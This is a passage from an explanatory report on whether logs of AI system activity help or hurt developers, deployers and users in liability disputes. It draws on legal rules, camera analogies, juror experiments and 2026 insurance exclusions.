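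Recent proposals in Congress would increase liability instead. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act aims to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under such a rule, proof of careful training might not help a developer much, but a log could still be decisive if it showed that a user had ordered the harmful action.

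A rebuttable presumption, like the one in Colorado's original law, seems a better reward for disclosure than immunity. Developers that test and publish would gain some protection, but claimants could still win by showing that a document was false or that the company had ignored an affordable repair. Because this protection would be less certain than immunity, it would persuade fewer developers to disclose.

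### Why companies avoid writing things down

A company can avoid creating a damaging record by not looking for the problem. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose test results can lead a seller not to test. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American injury law can also discourage testing. Victims usually have to prove that a chemical harmed them, so a manufacturer that never studies the chemical's safety can be harder to sue than one that does.

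Jurors may add to this incentive. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave hypothetical cases about dangerous products to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish companies for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A company that had placed a higher value on each life could face larger damages, perhaps because participants used that figure as a starting point. The participants did not deliberate as a real jury would.

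More direct evidence shows that fear of discovery changes what companies write. Google trained employees to "communicate with care" and often to include lawyers in sensitive emails. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, hearing the US government's case over Google's search business, criticised the company's efforts to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods conducted more than 60 interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers handling data breaches often told investigators not to put their findings or recommendations in a written report.

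This evidence is stronger on writing and sharing results than on testing. A company has other reasons to test, since accidents cost money and customers may ask for results. Negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have discovered, so ignorance is not a complete defence. The EU's presumptions further weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer with no test results may struggle to rebut them.

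### What privilege and later repairs can protect

Legal privilege lets a company keep some records from its opponents. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects ordinary facts, so a developer could not hide a chat log by emailing it to a lawyer. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

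Privilege can also make safety worse. One of the main concerns Schwarcz and his colleagues raised was that engineers may not learn what went wrong if only lawyers see a report. Privilege can also conceal misconduct, so courts deny it when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, applied this exception to Meta, concluding that its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta denied wrongdoing and said nobody had deleted any research. Privilege may offer less protection in Europe because, as Reed Smith notes, many EU countries do not extend it to in-house lawyers.

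A narrower privilege for safety analysis might work better. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations, but not the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect engineers' candid discussion of an incident while leaving the logs available to claimants. It would need to define analysis strictly, or companies would label unwelcome test results as protected analysis. US federal courts have mostly refused to create a general privilege for self-criticism without a statute.

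Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses the related fear that fixing a problem will be treated as an admission of fault. If, after an injury, a company makes a change that would have made the injury less likely, the claimant cannot use the change to prove negligence or a defect. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in federal court, for example, OpenAI could invoke the rule to stop claimants from citing its more flexible threshold for contacting police as proof that the old one was negligent.

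The protection has gaps. A claimant can mention the change for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that it was. The rule does not cover changes made before the claimant's own injury, so a repair prompted by one user's death could be evidence in a lawsuit over a later death. Many courts also admit the investigation that led to a repair, even when they exclude the repair.

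California has a similar rule for negligence claims, but its Supreme Court decided in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products. If OpenAI added a safeguard after Adam Raine's death, his parents could therefore try to use it in court in San Francisco to show that ChatGPT's earlier design was defective.

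## Does protection by record speed adoption or slow it?

Recording seems to spread most easily when the party it protects also decides whether to buy the equipment. Police chiefs and trucking companies have installed cameras partly to defend themselves in court, even though truck drivers strongly dislike being filmed. Adoption may be harder for AI, because a log showing that the developer was not at fault can leave the customer to pay for the harm.

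Before a logged AI system can be widely used, the people it records have to accept it, the developer has to keep the logs, a deployer has to buy the system, and users have to trust it. Protection could encourage some of these decisions and discourage others. There is very little direct research on how AI logs affect adoption, so most of the evidence comes from cameras, experiments with mock jurors and the insurance market.

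### Police officers mostly like their cameras

In Police Magazine's *Exclusive Police Survey* (2018), 45% of 422 officers who had worn a body camera said it had cleared them of a false claim. More than a third said video had got them or someone else in their agency into trouble. Because the second figure includes colleagues, it is not comparable with the first, and the share of officers who got into trouble themselves was presumably lower.

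Among readers who chose to answer a magazine's survey, 88% called body cameras a good thing, though the magazine itself considered the response too weak to be definitive. Nearly 20% said they had used a camera of their own before their agency supplied one, which is better evidence of acceptance than a favourable opinion. Others had reservations, including one officer who felt less safe and was "afraid of using force because of how it will look on the camera".

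Of the officers who wore cameras, 81% said their agency required them. The criminologist Cynthia Lum told Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the Campbell review, that police leaders had openly said they were adopting cameras to hold citizens accountable. She said agencies also believed the cameras could protect them.

Sullivan (2004), in *Police Experiences with Recording Custodial Interrogations*, surveyed 238 agencies in 38 US states that recorded interviews with felony suspects, and found that detectives who had tried recording also strongly supported it. A recording could refute a claim that detectives had threatened a suspect or invented a confession. However, the survey left out agencies that had tried recording and given it up.

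John E. Reid and Associates' *New Survey on Videotaping Interrogations* (2004) partly avoids that problem. It covered 800 officers in Alaska and Minnesota, where the law required recording, so reluctant officers had to record as well. The officers generally thought that recording had not made them worse at questioning suspects. But the firm had trained all of them in its own interrogation method, and had an interest in showing that the method worked on camera.

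### Truck drivers dislike cameras that often clear them

In 2023 the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of a US trucking association, published a study of cameras that film truck drivers at work. Among 650 drivers who used them, average approval was 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10. ATRI also asked lawyers, other litigation experts and insurers how the footage affected disputes, and the trade news site Truckinginfo reported their estimates.

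| Camera and type of dispute | Footage cleared the driver | Footage showed negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing, lawsuits | 49% | 39% |
| Driver-facing, insurance claims | 52% | 38% |
| Road-facing, lawsuits | 63% | 36% |

These figures are estimates by people who mostly work for the defence, not counts from case files. Road-facing cameras probably rate better because they film the other vehicle, while a driver-facing camera can catch the driver looking at a phone. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* also reports that 86% of cases with driver-facing footage ended in a settlement, but most lawsuits settle anyway.

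Drivers are filmed every working day but may benefit from the camera only after a crash. FleetOwner reported that women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, and that some said staff who reviewed footage had sexually harassed them. Approval was 87% higher where companies used the footage for specific preventive safety measures, but a score 87% above 2.24 would still be below the midpoint of the scale.

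Drivers also preferred cameras that save video only after an event such as hard braking. *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) reports that their approval was 22% higher for these cameras than for those that record continuously. Drivers who had used the cameras approved of them more, perhaps because they had grown used to them or because drivers who hated them had moved to other employers.

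The legal experts had their own reasons to prefer a smaller record. In a lawsuit, a claimant's lawyer can search hours of ordinary driving for minor lapses, and 42% of the experts had seen a continuous camera capture something damaging. But 77% had seen an event-based camera miss critical behaviour. The experts recommended that companies periodically delete footage that shows no incident. They also warned that if a company repeatedly coaches a driver about a habit that later causes a crash, the coaching can count against the company.

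Legal pressure can lead trucking companies to install cameras even if drivers do not want them. ATRI advised fleets without driver-facing cameras to prepare a "thorough justification" to protect themselves in lawsuits, Trucking Dive reported. More recently, CarrierAtlas described anecdotal signs that drivers are becoming more accepting of cameras, while very large jury awards push companies to install them for their defence. ATRI's *Highlighted Research* lists a June 2026 form for collecting data on the cameras' safety effects, so many companies bought them before the industry had strong evidence that they prevent crashes.

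### Will developers choose to keep logs?

AI developers have similar reasons to keep records. Logs help engineers find faults and may help the developer in court. If most developers keep detailed logs, one without them may have to explain why, as a trucking company without cameras might.

AI developers also have the same reasons to record less as the trucking lawyers, since a log of near misses can become proof that a developer knew of a danger. Some customers want less recording too, and developers have offered them agreements to store nothing. Participation in flight-data programmes grew after the FAA promised not to use the data for punishment. A safe harbour could similarly encourage AI developers to keep logs, but nobody has yet tested one for AI.

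### Who pays when a log clears the developer?

When a log clears the developer, the cost of the harm moves to the deployer, the user or the victim. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to check prescriptions, and a patient suffers $1 million of harm. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the system failed to warn the staff or the staff ignored its warning, so the developer and the hospital each pay half.

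| Evidence | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| No log | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Log shows that staff ignored a correct warning | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Log shows that the system gave no warning | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the two explanations are equally likely, the hospital pays an average of $500,000 with or without a log. But if the developer holds the only copy and produces it only when it helps the developer, the hospital pays $1 million half the time and $500,000 the other half, an average of $750,000. If such an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the developer's control of the log costs the hospital an average of $2,500 a year. Legal penalties for withholding evidence would reduce this amount, but only if the hospital can show that a log existed.

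A hospital that understood this could ask for a lower price, its own copy of the log, or a contract that makes the developer cover part of any loss. A small clinic may have too little bargaining power to get any of these, and a single $1 million payment could force it to close.

Shifting the loss to the hospital can also help prevent injuries. If its staff ignore correct warnings, the hospital can do more than the developer to prevent the next injury, and having to pay gives it a reason to. But if the log shows that neither the hospital nor the developer was careless, the patient may receive nothing under negligence law. Without the log, both might have paid to settle.

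### Do jurors punish doctors for using AI?

Some legal scholars worried that courts would penalise doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI system, and that doctors would therefore avoid such systems. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose.

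Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants, including German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
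|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Doctors gained no protection by rejecting unusual advice. In 2020 participants considered it slightly more reasonable to accept such advice, and the later samples showed no significant difference. Participants rated rejecting standard advice as the least reasonable choice, but a doctor who did so had also given an unusual dose, so the low rating reflects both decisions. Among Americans, the gap between the ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed.

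These results suggest that liability need not stop doctors from following AI advice once they have it. They do not show whether a hospital should buy the system, because the AI gave advice in every version of the story.

A later experiment did include a version without AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these figures for a missed brain bleed.

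| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |

A recorded warning therefore hurt the radiologist much more than agreement with the AI helped. The error rate in the last row is the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain a bleed. Bernstein said telling people about the AI's errors also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it, and suspects that many people otherwise think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect".

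Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI finds 18 of them but also raises false alarms on 98 of the other 980. Fewer than one in six of its 116 warnings are correct. A jury that sees only one correct warning, and not the error rate, may think the radiologist was reckless to dismiss it. A log of all 116 would be a much better defence, so a hospital has reason to keep records of the false alarms too.

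### Does the penalty make AI a bad purchase?

Although an ignored warning is costly in court, the AI could still reduce a hospital's total liability by preventing injuries. If a radiologist working alone would miss 100 bleeds, and the percentages in Bernstein's experiment are taken as the chance of losing each case, the hospital would lose 56 cases without AI. With an AI that finds 80 of the 100 bleeds, the number of lost cases depends on how the radiologist responds to its warnings.

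| Correct warnings the radiologist acts on | Cases the hospital loses |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Half | 40 |
| All | 10 |

The hospital gains overall if the radiologist acts on more than about 23% of the correct warnings. The calculation leaves out the price of the system and the cost of following up false alarms. It also assumes that every injury leads to a trial, though most do not. The experiment measured individual opinions rather than verdicts reached after discussion.

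How a hospital uses the AI can also change how jurors see a mistake. In a second experiment by the same group, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist who had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Reading every scan twice takes longer, though, which reduces one of the main benefits of buying the AI. Nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something, according to AJMC (2026).

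Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI, because a recorded disagreement "will be used against you". Patients may then have unnecessary tests, much as fetal monitoring led to extra caesareans. The incentive is strongest where hospitals keep the AI's findings on the stored images permanently, as *Radiologist burnout* reports some do.

It is unclear how many doctors let worries about accountability affect what they use. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys and estimated that 38% of respondents worried about who would be accountable for an AI's misdiagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 73%. Those who worried may still have used the tools.

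### What insurers excluded in 2026

A deployer left with the loss may also find that its insurance does not cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each exclusion removes from a business's liability cover.

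| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The insurer Berkley had already introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion in its policies for directors and professionals. It excludes claims arising from almost any use or development of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

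More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use, according to an opinion article in *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips warns that broadly worded exclusions could let an insurer refuse a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. A log might show whether the tool or the person was to blame, but that would not help the policyholder if the policy excludes any loss connected to AI.

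John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, defended them, arguing that insurers that can't exclude a new risk might refuse to insure a business at all. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Marsh sells cover and Lam's employer sells the exclusion wording.

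Some insurers may charge for AI risk instead of excluding it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that customers may reject policies with sweeping exclusions, which gives insurers a reason to offer AI cover at an extra price. So far, insurers have more commonly excluded AI risks than expressly covered them, according to the law firm Fenwick. Most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

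### Do insurers ask for logs?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents, created a certificate called AIUC-1 that gives companies access to its insurance. Activity logging is one of the certificate's 51 requirements, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

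myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity* reproduces the logging requirement. Companies must record enough to support the investigation of incidents, for example the system's inputs, processing steps and outputs, and must set suitable retention periods and access controls. Protection against tampering is optional. A company could therefore hold the certificate while keeping a log that it can secretly edit, which would be weak evidence in a dispute with a customer.

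AIUC argues that its model gives businesses what Fortune (2025) called "a concrete reason to adopt sooner". That may be true, but Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified unsafe agents. This incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of the risk AIUC itself carries.

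There is little sign that other insurers have made logging a standard condition. An expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that insurers consistently consider how a company governs its AI. Truck insurers have also been cautious about driver-facing cameras. None of those in ATRI's survey required them, although 35% required road-facing cameras. Only 21% offered discounts for driver-facing cameras, ranging from 1% to 10% of the premium.

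Insurers could still gain a lot from better data. insuranceintel argues in *ISO Makes AI Excludable* that AI claims are hard to investigate when companies have not kept logs, prompts and records of model versions. Logs also capture near misses, so an insurer could learn how often a system fails before many claims come in.

Suppose, in the hospital example, an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $1 million claim is between 0.5% and 3%. If it charges for the worst case, cover will cost $30,000 a year before expenses. If logs from similar hospitals show that the chance is about 1%, a competitor could charge $10,000. The $20,000 saving would be eight times the $2,500 that the hospital loses when the developer controls the log. But the logs might show that the chance is 3%. The premium would then stay high, and some hospitals would sensibly decide not to buy the system.

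Some obstacles to insurance would remain even with better logs. If thousands of companies use the same model, one faulty update could harm many of their customers at once. An insurer might be unable to pay all the claims, even if it knew the exact chance of this happening.

### Does logging put users off?

People who expect others to read what they type may avoid a chatbot, or they may keep using it but leave out sensitive details. The second reaction is harder to detect because the number of users would stay the same. It could also make the chatbot less useful, for instance if someone asks about a drug without mentioning an illness.

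Research on other services suggests this worry is reasonable. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Public interest in terrorism may also have been fading after the Boston Marathon bombing that April, so surveillance may not explain the whole drop.

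Several officers told Police Magazine that some people who might once have talked to them would not talk to an officer wearing a body camera, sometimes even when it was off. Those people gained little from a recording that mainly protected the officer. Chatbot users are in a similar position if the developer keeps the log and can use it in court.

When a 2025 order made OpenAI keep deleted chats, researchers could have studied chatbots directly by comparing what people asked before and after they learned of the order. No such comparison seems to have been published. Surveys would be a poor substitute, since people often say they care about privacy and then use the service anyway.

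Logs could also increase trust if they benefited users. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada because he had kept his own screenshot of the chatbot's answer. If a company gave customers a permanent copy of each conversation, such claims would be easier to prove, and customers might be more willing to rely on its chatbot's answers.

### How much could logs change adoption?

Logs are more likely to affect which AI systems people use, and for what, than whether they use AI at all. Phillips cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations reported regular AI use in at least one part of their business. They adopted it before insurers had settled what to cover and before courts had decided most of the lawsuits over AI, so legal uncertainty has evidently not been a major barrier to ordinary uses.

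An AI error in prescribing drugs or making payments can cause a $1 million loss, which is rare when the task is drafting emails. A hospital or bank is likely to want detailed logs for these high-risk uses, since it has to investigate errors anyway and its insurer may eventually charge less. It also faces the greatest risk of taking on the developer's share of the blame, so it has good reason to insist on its own copy of the log before signing a contract. Users have less reason to want logs of private conversations. A person asking a chatbot about depression, for example, gains little from a permanent record and may have much to lose if others read it.
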